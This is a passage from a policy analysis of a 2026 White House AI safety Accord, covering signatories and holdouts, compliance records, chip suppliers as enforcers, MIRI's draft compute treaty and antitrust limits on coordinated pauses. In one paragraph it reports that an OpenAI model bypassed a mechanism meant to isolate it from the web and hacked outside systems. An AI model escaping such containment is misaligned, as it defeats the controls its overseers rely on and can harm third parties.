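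OpenAI, one of the signatories, had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. Altman told CNBC that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI halted the rollout without an agreement, and the Accord does not oblige its rivals to do the same.

### What the signatories have done since

In early October 2026, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

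Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the Accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system through which companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar failures. The President's science advisers will write a report on AI risk. The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but participants at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules that could back up the warning.

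The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies met and agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027. The board committee deadline is worded less firmly: each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

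These dates require more of some companies than of others. OpenAI had outside organisations examining its safeguards in November, and Anthropic had promised evaluators lasting access in September. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had made no comparable promise in response to Amodei's essay, so their choice of auditor will be the first real evidence of whether the Accord has changed anything. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could therefore meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on 30 December and still learn nothing about its own controls for another year.

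### Who is missing, and what their absence defeats

A company that hasn't signed can defeat an attempt to delay a capability, keep it behind safeguards or reduce the total risk of accidents. Which of these it defeats depends on how close it is to the frontier of AI development and whether it publishes its models' weights.

Meta is the most important Western company to have refused an agreement. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the European Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Code doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so Meta's refusal doesn't speed up development. But it does weaken common safeguards, because Meta is one of the five developers near the front and has not accepted the Code's rules on assessing risks and reporting incidents. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other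 way that it complies.

Meta's two decisions are consistent. It refused detailed rules written under a regulator with enforcement powers, but refusing everything would have been hard to defend two months after Amodei and others began calling for such rules in the United States. Signing a one-page text of its own that carried no penalties was much less burdensome. Zuckerberg explained the decision to sign by calling the Accord "a start", and one "that the whole industry could come to".

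xAI supported the Code's safety chapter but considered the other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. Its partial refusal therefore does little damage to any of the three aims, since the chapter it signed is the one about catastrophic risks. Someone who counted only full signatures would place xAI beside Meta, though on safety it had accepted the same text as Anthropic.

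Surprisingly, Microsoft and Amazon have not joined the Accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were both at the lunch where the other executives agreed to it. Their companies are unlikely to have found the content too demanding, because both had signed in Seoul and accepted the whole European Code. Neither has a model of its own that is clearly within a year of the lead, so a coalition seeking six months of delay could do without them as developers. But they add to the risk of accidents, and each has the money and chips to move closer to the lead. Their data centres also run other companies' models, which gives them more influence than their own models do.

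Among Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax signed in Seoul, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed the Chinese commitments instead, so they may object less to making safety promises than to making them in a forum led by Western governments. The United States did not seek China's participation in the Accord. The two governments had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, but Trump told reporters that he "didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

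The absence of Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu does the most harm to safeguards. All three are probably five to nine months behind and have released open-weight models, so any capability that the Accord's signatories safeguard may be freely available within a year. Their absence also limits any delay the signatories could agree on to the same five to nine months. It does less harm to accident prevention, where the loss is proportional to the danger each absent company adds.

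Mistral also publishes weights, but its absence from the Accord matters much less at present because anyone who wants a capable model without safeguards can download a stronger Chinese one. Mistral would become important if Moonshot and the others stopped publishing theirs.

Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence did not exist when most of these agreements began, and they are too far behind, or too secretive, for their signatures to have much effect yet. A new laboratory may also have trouble finding out what it would be agreeing to. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that a separate voluntary framework came out of a White House meeting in August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Smaller laboratories are unhappy that the government has not published it. To admit new laboratories while they are still far behind, the coalition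 will have to show them its rules.

Meta and Nvidia, both members of the Accord, have published open-weight models. None of the Accord's four layers forbids this, although publishing a model's weights rules out the monitoring during deployment that the first layer calls for.

### Signing and complying

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) scored the sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was little more than half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, so some of those eleven were probably doing more than their scores suggest, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

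The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline and required a document. By December 2025 the evaluation group METR had counted twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy, all of them signatories. The other eight of the twenty signatories, which had no published policy by that count, included Mistral, Zhipu and MiniMax. All three release open-weight models, so their mistakes would be the hardest to reverse.

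Twelve out of twenty is still evidence that the commitment achieved something. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such frameworks before the summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs around the February 2025 deadline, though xAI's was only a draft. Some of them might have done so anyway, but the timing suggests that large companies will act when there is a deadline and a document that everyone can look for. That is a reason to take the Accord's new dates seriously, though a company can hire an auditor without publishing anything.

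xAI shows how a company can keep to the letter of a commitment for a while and miss its purpose. Its February draft applied to future models, and the company promised a final version within three months. May passed without one. xAI released Grok 4, then level with the best models in the world, in July 2025, and published the finished framework in August. For the release that mattered most, it had no final policy.

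Google had a framework, but its safety reporting was disputed. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Some sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments can be read either way, because they call for openness about safety testing but set no deadline for publishing a report.

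The published frameworks are also weak by the standards of other dangerous industries. SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve in late 2025 on 65 criteria taken from risk management in those industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. SaferAI calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52 percent.

Signing does not reliably predict a company's overall safety practice. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and Zhipu, which had signed in Seoul, each got a D. DeepSeek, which had not signed, also got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. The institute's own views affect what it measures, and Chinese companies may disclose less because their regulators ask for documents in private. Still, if signing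 had changed much at Meta, xAI and Zhipu, they should have scored clearly better than DeepSeek.

OpenAI had signed every commitment open to it and had one of the oldest safety frameworks. Even so, in 2026 the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). On the day the Accord was signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that report is right, OpenAI had warnings and failed to act on them, which the Accord's second and fourth layers are supposed to prevent. A board committee that received the warnings directly might have acted on them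 if its members were willing to overrule the executives.

Anthropic changed its promise before it had to act on it. The Seoul text has no exception for careless rivals, but Anthropic's policy since February 2026 and OpenAI's framework both have one. If Seoul let each signatory set and revise its own thresholds, as the two companies could argue, then the Seoul promise to stop was never firmer than the frameworks meant to carry it out.

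### Broad membership and weak terms

Critics think the companies signed the Accord because it requires so little of them. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to, and Deutscher says the same of several of its practices. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the text mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it, and that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

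Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, concentrates on the third layer. The Accord does not define who is qualified to audit a frontier model, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main dangers, and still meet the commitment. Customers and regulators would then learn very little from a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter requirements, but the gap is plain from the Accord's text. She proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. None of these would slow a company down, so the signatories could adopt them without losing any commercial advantage.

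The table gives mixed support to the idea that weaker terms attract more signatories. Microsoft and Amazon signed the European Code before the Accord, even though the Accord is less demanding. Meta and SpaceXAI fit the idea better, since both accepted the Accord in full and neither accepted all of the Code. Besides the burden of the terms, these decisions probably depended on who wrote the text, who would enforce it and who else was taking part.

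How much weak terms matter depends on whether the aim is to prevent accidents or to delay development. In the earlier example of seven invented developers, each with a hazard of 0.1, the chance of catastrophe falls from 50 to 37 percent if three of them cut their hazard by four fifths. A weaker agreement among all seven would match that if each cut its hazard by about a third. If each cut it by only a tenth, the chance would be 47 percent, a much smaller reduction than the three would achieve by themselves. A broad agreement can therefore compete with a narrow one on accidents, but only if its terms have some real effect. It cannot compete on delay unless it limits development, however many developers join.

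Defenders of the Accord reply that the signatories can tighten the terms later, once they are used to working together. Amodei, who wanted far more, signed and called the Accord a start. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they wrote that it might in time make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". The text had no dates at first, but it had acquired five deadlines within ten weeks. But David Sacks presented the Accord as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility. If the administration comes to share that view, the Accord may become an argument against doing more.

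The Montreal Protocol shows that tightening an agreement later can work. In 1987 its parties agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought the date forward to 1996. But the protocol limited the dangerous activity from the beginning, so the parties only had to change a number. They could also tighten existing limits by a two-thirds majority vote that bound all parties, including those that had voted against it.

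The Accord has no numerical limit to adjust and no vote that could bind a reluctant member. A waiting period or a cap on capability research would be a new kind of obligation, and each of the six companies could refuse it. Meta might, since it has already turned down a text once the obligations became detailed and were backed by a regulator. SpaceXAI is probably close enough to the leading developers that its refusal would matter too. The audits could still make a later agreement on pace easier to reach, because companies that already let outsiders check their safeguards would need fewer new arrangements to let them check compute.

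## Chip makers and cloud companies as members

Every frontier developer gets its computing power from the same few companies. If those suppliers enforced a restraint on their customers, fewer developers would need to agree to it, and the restraint could cover laboratories not yet founded. Its effect would depend on how each developer gets its chips. Suppliers could stop a company that rents its compute, but they could only slow down one that already owns its chips, and China makes some chips of its own.

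### From lithography to the cloud

Making an AI chip begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuits on a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips fast enough to keep it supplied with data.

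Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Machine Behind AI's *Chip Design* gives estimates of 80 to 92 percent for its share of those in data centres. Google, Amazon and others also design chips for their own use, mostly with help from Broadcom. Nvidia's share of sales overstates its control, because until recently Google kept nearly all of its TPU chips in its own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that these chips gave Google more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were the next three largest owners of AI compute.

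| Stage | Main companies | Approximate share | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | All extreme ultraviolet machines | Refuse to sell or service machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC | 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, more for the most advanced chips | Refuse or ration orders, check whom a chip is for |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all high-bandwidth memory in 2025 | Refuse or ration supply |
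| Chip design | Nvidia | 80–92% of AI chips in data centres | Refuse sales, identify buyers, limit the size of their clusters |
| Custom chip design | Broadcom | 70% of custom AI chips | Refuse to help design or supply them |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Just over 60% of the cloud market in late 2025 | Refuse customers, cap cluster size, report large training runs |

The companies with the fewest competitors take the longest to affect a developer. If ASML stopped selling machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they already have. A cloud company could cut off a customer within hours, but the customer could then try dozens of other providers.

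Companies early in the supply chain also know less about who will use the chips. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese company, Sophgo, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in one of Huawei's AI processors. By then Huawei had stockpiled these chips.

Memory makers have unusual power now because their products are scarce. According to Parekh, TSMC is considering making an advanced type of memory at Nvidia's request, which would give it control of even more of the supply chain. China's CXMT and YMTC also make memory, and they would have a reason to move into the most advanced kinds if the other makers refused to sell.

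Nvidia sells networking equipment as well as processors, so it could limit how many chips a buyer joins into one cluster. But only the company running the data centre can see how customers use the chips. It can estimate the size of a training run with

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds.

Twenty thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 990 trillion operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months. A cloud company renting out these chips knows nearly all these numbers from its billing records, without reading the customer's code. However, those records do not show whether the customer was training a model or running one for its users. A customer could also split the work between two cloud companies, which would notice only if they pooled their records.

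### Which developers a supplier could stop

Developers differ in how much of their compute someone else could take away.

| Developers | Source of compute | Who could stop them quickly | Who could slow them down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own TPUs | Nobody | TSMC, Broadcom, memory makers |
| Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Amazon | Mostly chips they own | Nobody | Nvidia, TSMC, memory makers |
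| Anthropic, OpenAI | Mostly rented, from several companies | Their cloud companies, acting together | Nvidia, Google, TSMC |
| New laboratories | Rented or not yet bought | Cloud companies and chip designers together | The same companies |
| Moonshot | Partly rented abroad | Nobody, unless it has too little compute in China | Foreign cloud companies |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek | Chips they own, plus Chinese supply | Nobody | Nvidia, TSMC, foreign cloud companies |

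OpenAI once rented its compute from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. Both have since found more suppliers. In October 2026, Parekh reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, that Oracle would rent them out, and that about $400 billion of Anthropic's future compute commitments were tied to TPUs. Anthropic has also become the biggest customer of Musk's AI company, according to *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia* (Parekh, 2026). Each new supplier makes it less likely that a single supplier could stop either developer.

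In the earlier example of seven invented developers, D trails the leader, A, by four months and would reach capability level L in ten months. Suppose chip makers refuse to sell D any more chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that worldwide AI compute grew 2.6 times in a year. If D's compute would otherwise have grown at that rate, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, D would now reach L a little after month 12, so the refusal would add only about two months to the coalition's delay.

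Cloud companies could do much more. If D rents three quarters of its compute, then loses that share and cannot replace it, D reaches L in about month 25. If D rents all of its compute and loses it in the same way, it never reaches L.

Suppose that A, C and G own their chips, while B, D, E and F rent from two cloud companies, X and Y, and cannot get chips elsewhere. Without the cloud companies as members, a six-month delay required five developers and a nine-month delay required six, but A, C, X and Y are enough for either. Both X and Y are pivotal, because if one of them left, it could rent chips to the other's former customers. The delay still cannot last longer than nine months, because G would then reach L on its own chips.

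Recruiting real suppliers in place of developers would shrink the coalition much less than this in the short term. A six-month delay probably requires Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. The last three have their own data centres and would have to join either way. Replacing Anthropic and OpenAI with their suppliers would require at least Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, so the coalition would grow. It would also lose the two companies that have made the most specific promises to slow down or accept limits.

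Suppliers matter more for a twelve-month delay, which probably requires between 10 and 16 developers, many of them Chinese. If losing its compute abroad halved Moonshot's speed, as the company's own forecast suggests, and L were six months of a leader's work away, a five-month lag would grow to 16 months, and the coalition could leave Moonshot out. If MiniMax and StepFun depend on foreign compute to the same extent, and the suppliers also held back Mistral, the coalition would need only 7 to 12 developers, but it would also have to include the suppliers.

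The best reason to include suppliers is that they could bind new laboratories. A founder starts with no chips, and far fewer companies sell advanced AI chips than invest in start-ups. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the larger cloud companies could sell only to laboratories that promised to accept the coalition's rules once they came within a year of the frontier. TSMC, which makes most of these chips, could support the arrangement by refusing to manufacture for any new chip designer that would not impose the same condition.

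### Chips already sold and cheaper training

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 the world had AI compute equal to more than 15 million H100s. Chip makers cannot withhold chips that are already in data centres. At the growth rate Li reports, the chips installed today will provide less than 40 percent of the world's compute in a year. But an outsider needs only enough chips to reach L, however many others have.

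RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole national industry more easily than a single training run. A country needs millions of chips to offer AI throughout its economy, but one determined company can train a strong model with a small fraction of them. Delaying the development of strong models therefore depends on that company.

Training also becomes cheaper. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, and an outsider has 1/G of what it needs to reach L and can never buy more, the shortage holds it back for

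years = log G ÷ log 3.

A ninefold shortage therefore lasts two years, and a hundredfold shortage about four. Progress can also come in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed sevenfold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

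### Supply inside China and rentals outside it

Huawei is China's main source of AI chips that foreign suppliers do not control. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even if it made far more chips than public estimates suggest. Export controls keep the best chipmaking equipment from SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, so SMIC has to use an older process.

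Even a small percentage of Nvidia's output is a lot of chips. If the world's compute grows 2.6 times during 2026 and Nvidia accounts for at least half of the increase, 4 percent of Nvidia's production would equal about half a million H100s. That is more than twice the size of the Memphis cluster where xAI trained Grok 3, even after xAI doubled it. CFR's assumptions are deliberately generous to Huawei, and Chinese developers would have to share the chips. But if the government gave them all to one project, that project could do a very large training run without a foreign supplier.

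Withholding only the newest chips from China would do little. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese labs could use Nvidia's older Hopper chips to match American training clusters for about 50 percent more money. A supplier that joined a coalition would have to stop selling older chips to China too.

Some Chinese companies use American chips without importing them. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Controls that apply only to exports don't cover such rentals. A coalition that included the cloud companies would find rented chips easier to control than chips smuggled into China, which nobody can switch off, because the owner of a data centre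 can cut off a customer. Many of these owners are small, so Nvidia might have to make the coalition's rules a condition of selling to them.

That would require Nvidia to know its customers better than it has. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators he thought people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. When the committee asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, Huang said he had not believed it was doing so. However, according to headlines collected by AIAIAI.FYI's *Chips & compute*, Nvidia's general counsel testified that he told Huang "right away" about a block on sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. He also testified that Nvidia had blocked several deals by the server maker Super Micro because of concerns about who would use the chips. Nvidia can evidently refuse a sale when it has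 doubts, but it may learn the reason for doubt too late. Nobody knows how many smuggled chips it has missed, and Epoch AI does not try to model smuggling to mainland China in its estimates of chip ownership.

### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia made no commitments as a supplier when it signed the White House Accord. It did not agree to refuse sales, identify buyers or report large clusters. The accord's four layers of controls and auditing are meant for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Deutscher quotes the signatories as declaring each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", which does not cover what a company's customers do with its technology.

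Nvidia is also a minor AI developer, so the controls could apply to its own models. In June 2026 it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* gives the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index as 47.7, compared with 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

In his written testimony for the hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang set out three principles. The first is that the world's AI should run on American technology. The second is that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. The third is that open models matter to America's freedom to innovate, partly because they help researchers examine AI and make it safer. Huang added that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply.

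The first two principles favour selling widely. Taken literally, they would allow Nvidia to supply China as long as American customers came first and got more. A coalition trying to delay a capability would need Nvidia to restrict sales, at least to any developer that refused to join. In 2025 the Trump administration paused exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then reversed its decision after Huang lobbied the President, according to City Journal, which opposed the sales.

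Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's support for open models conflicts with a coalition's safeguards. While the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia signed a letter defending open weights, along with Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Open models also help Nvidia sell chips, since everyone who downloads one needs hardware to run it.

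Huang wrote that "no company alone can stop" smuggling and that industry and government must work together. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and export controls. The company has also deployed Fleet Intelligence, a system to help detect smuggled chips. The same staff and tools could help enforce a coalition's rules, but so far Nvidia has offered them only for enforcing government rules.

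### Suppliers with reasons to refuse

At present Nvidia would lose little by turning away a holdout. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), so another customer would buy the chips. If a slowdown led coalition members to buy fewer chips, holdouts could become more valuable customers just when the coalition most needed Nvidia to refuse them.

The design of the restraint affects whether suppliers would support it. Amodei once considered limiting the compute companies spend on capability research, but now prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Parekh points out that a compute cap would directly reduce demand for chips, while thresholds would not. A cap that covers only research, like Larsen and Dean's, lies somewhere in between, because companies would use the freed chips to serve customers and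 might keep buying more.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have a different conflict of interest, because they compete with some of the companies they supply. If Google had to report large training runs on its TPUs, it would learn when Anthropic was preparing a new model and roughly how large it was. It could also interpret the coalition's rules more strictly for Anthropic than for Gemini. Sending the reports to an independent body would solve the first problem, but the second would remain as long as Google decided who got chips.

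The conflict can also make a supplier too lenient. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. A cloud company that enforced a limit on such a customer would give up billions, and a competitor could take the business. Amazon would also lose as an investor, since it owns part of Anthropic. These companies would need assurance that all the others were enforcing the limit, just as developers want that assurance from one another.

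### Compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI thinks superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Its 2025 draft gives governments, rather than companies, the job of controlling compute. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform, and measures clusters by how many H100 chips would match their speed.

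| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster | More than 16 H100s or equivalent | Only in declared sites open to inspection |

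These limits would do far more than slow development. DeepSeek trained its December 2024 model, V3, with about three times the maximum computing power permitted, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that maximum by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not greatly improve them.

The cluster limit is very low so that cheating takes a long time. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, are roughly a millionth of the world's AI compute in January 2026. Running perfectly, they would need a week to perform 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. But they could reach the limit on further training of an existing model in ten weeks, so someone with a downloaded model and a cluster just small enough to escape inspection could break that rule within a few months.

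Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them to declared sites and register every chip. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would count until inspectors had certified their destruction. MIRI insists on including old chips because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

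Advances that reduce the compute needed for training would also undermine these limits. If the compute needed to reach a given capability kept falling threefold a year, then in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance frontier AI. Inspectors would police this ban partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

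Chip makers are few, so having them as members would let inspectors track new chips from the factory. Members could also deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. TSMC would be essential to both, but Taiwan would find it hard to sign because of its diplomatic status. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but international inspectors visit those facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States.

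The draft relies on both China's participation and control of chips. MIRI estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The draft would deny chips to everyone else to lengthen the second delay. This depends on China's help because Chinese factories could otherwise supply the countries that American and allied companies refused.

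## Competition law and legislation

The smallest coalition that could delay AI capabilities by about six months is probably Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Competition law exists to stop close rivals like these from agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei wrote in September that some coordination that would matter for pacing is "legally challenging" and needs government support. A statute would avoid this problem, because obeying a law is not conspiracy, but it would bind only the developers it covers.

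### Agreements condemned outright and agreements weighed

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement per se, meaning without hearing any justification. These include agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

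An agreement not to train or release models looks like a limit on output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that a court might still weigh its effects, because judges sometimes do so when they have little experience of a type of arrangement. But safety may not count as a benefit. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

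In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) says a court might be more lenient with AI developers than with engineers, because the dangers of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never dealt with the companies. But Felstead doubts that a company's lawyers would rely on this. A company that loses pays three times the damages, and customers and state attorneys general can sue even if federal authorities approve of the agreement.

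Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit "technical development", which describes a cap on AI research better than anything in the Sherman Act. If an agreement restricts competition by its object, the regulator doesn't have to prove a harmful effect. Companies can still defend the agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place.

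Two European cases show that the legality of an agreement to withhold a product depends heavily on whether the product is better or worse than what remains on sale. In 1999 the European Commission allowed the makers of over 90 percent of Europe's washing machines to stop selling the least efficient ones, because buyers would save electricity and everyone would get cleaner air. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pause would withhold a model that is more useful but possibly also more dangerous, so the participating developers would have to show that the danger outweighed the usefulness.

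| Agreement | Section 1 of the Sherman Act | Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety standard | Courts normally weigh its effects | Usually lawful if the process is open and compliance is voluntary |
| Shared release delay | High risk of outright condemnation | Probably a restriction by object, lawful only if it meets the four conditions |
| Shared cap on research | Same risk, though courts have less experience of it | Same, and the treaty names limits on technical development |

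Competition law poses a much greater risk to a coalition that delays releases than to one that works on safeguards or accident prevention. Developers could probably agree lawfully on common tests for dangerous capabilities. If they also agreed that nobody would release a model before June, they would be exposed to liability, however good their reasons were.

### Pauses that work and pauses that are lawful

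Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for coordinated pausing in 2023. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until all of them meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each:

- Voluntary pausing: each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. The risk is low because there is no agreement.
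- Pausing agreement: the developers sign a contract. This is the riskiest version.
- Mutual auditor: each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause when told to. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- Legal requirement: a law tells developers when to pause. Complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

Without a law, the form of pause that carries the least antitrust risk is also the weakest. Felstead points out that commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defection would make a pause effective, but would also prove that the companies had an agreement. If five companies signed an agreement for a six-month slowdown with audited compute records, a plaintiff would have most of the evidence in writing.

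Conditional commitments fall between the first two versions. If Anthropic and OpenAI each publish their own conditions without negotiating, they may not have made an agreement under section 1. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, can also act against an invitation to collude. In 2006 it did so against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used an earnings call to tell a rival how their price war could end. A company that announced exactly how long it would stop training if Google also stopped would take a similar risk. Lawyers may therefore prefer vague conditions, which are less useful to rivals deciding whether to follow.

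The first antitrust suit came six days after Amodei's September essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind those products on behalf of other paying customers. The plaintiffs allege that the essay and the rival executives' replies the same day formed an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for a law or an exemption.

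The plaintiffs will have to show that an agreement existed, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour alone is not enough for such a case to proceed. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been engaging with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. That is evidence of contact, but not of a promise to slow down. Google later released four frontier models by mid-November, which is hard to reconcile with such a promise.

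### Guidance and a proposed exemption

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies are now revising the guidelines and opened a public inquiry in February 2026. In the meantime, a company can ask either agency for its view of a particular plan. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that answers often take months, so a six-month pause could lose much of its value before the companies knew whether they could start it.

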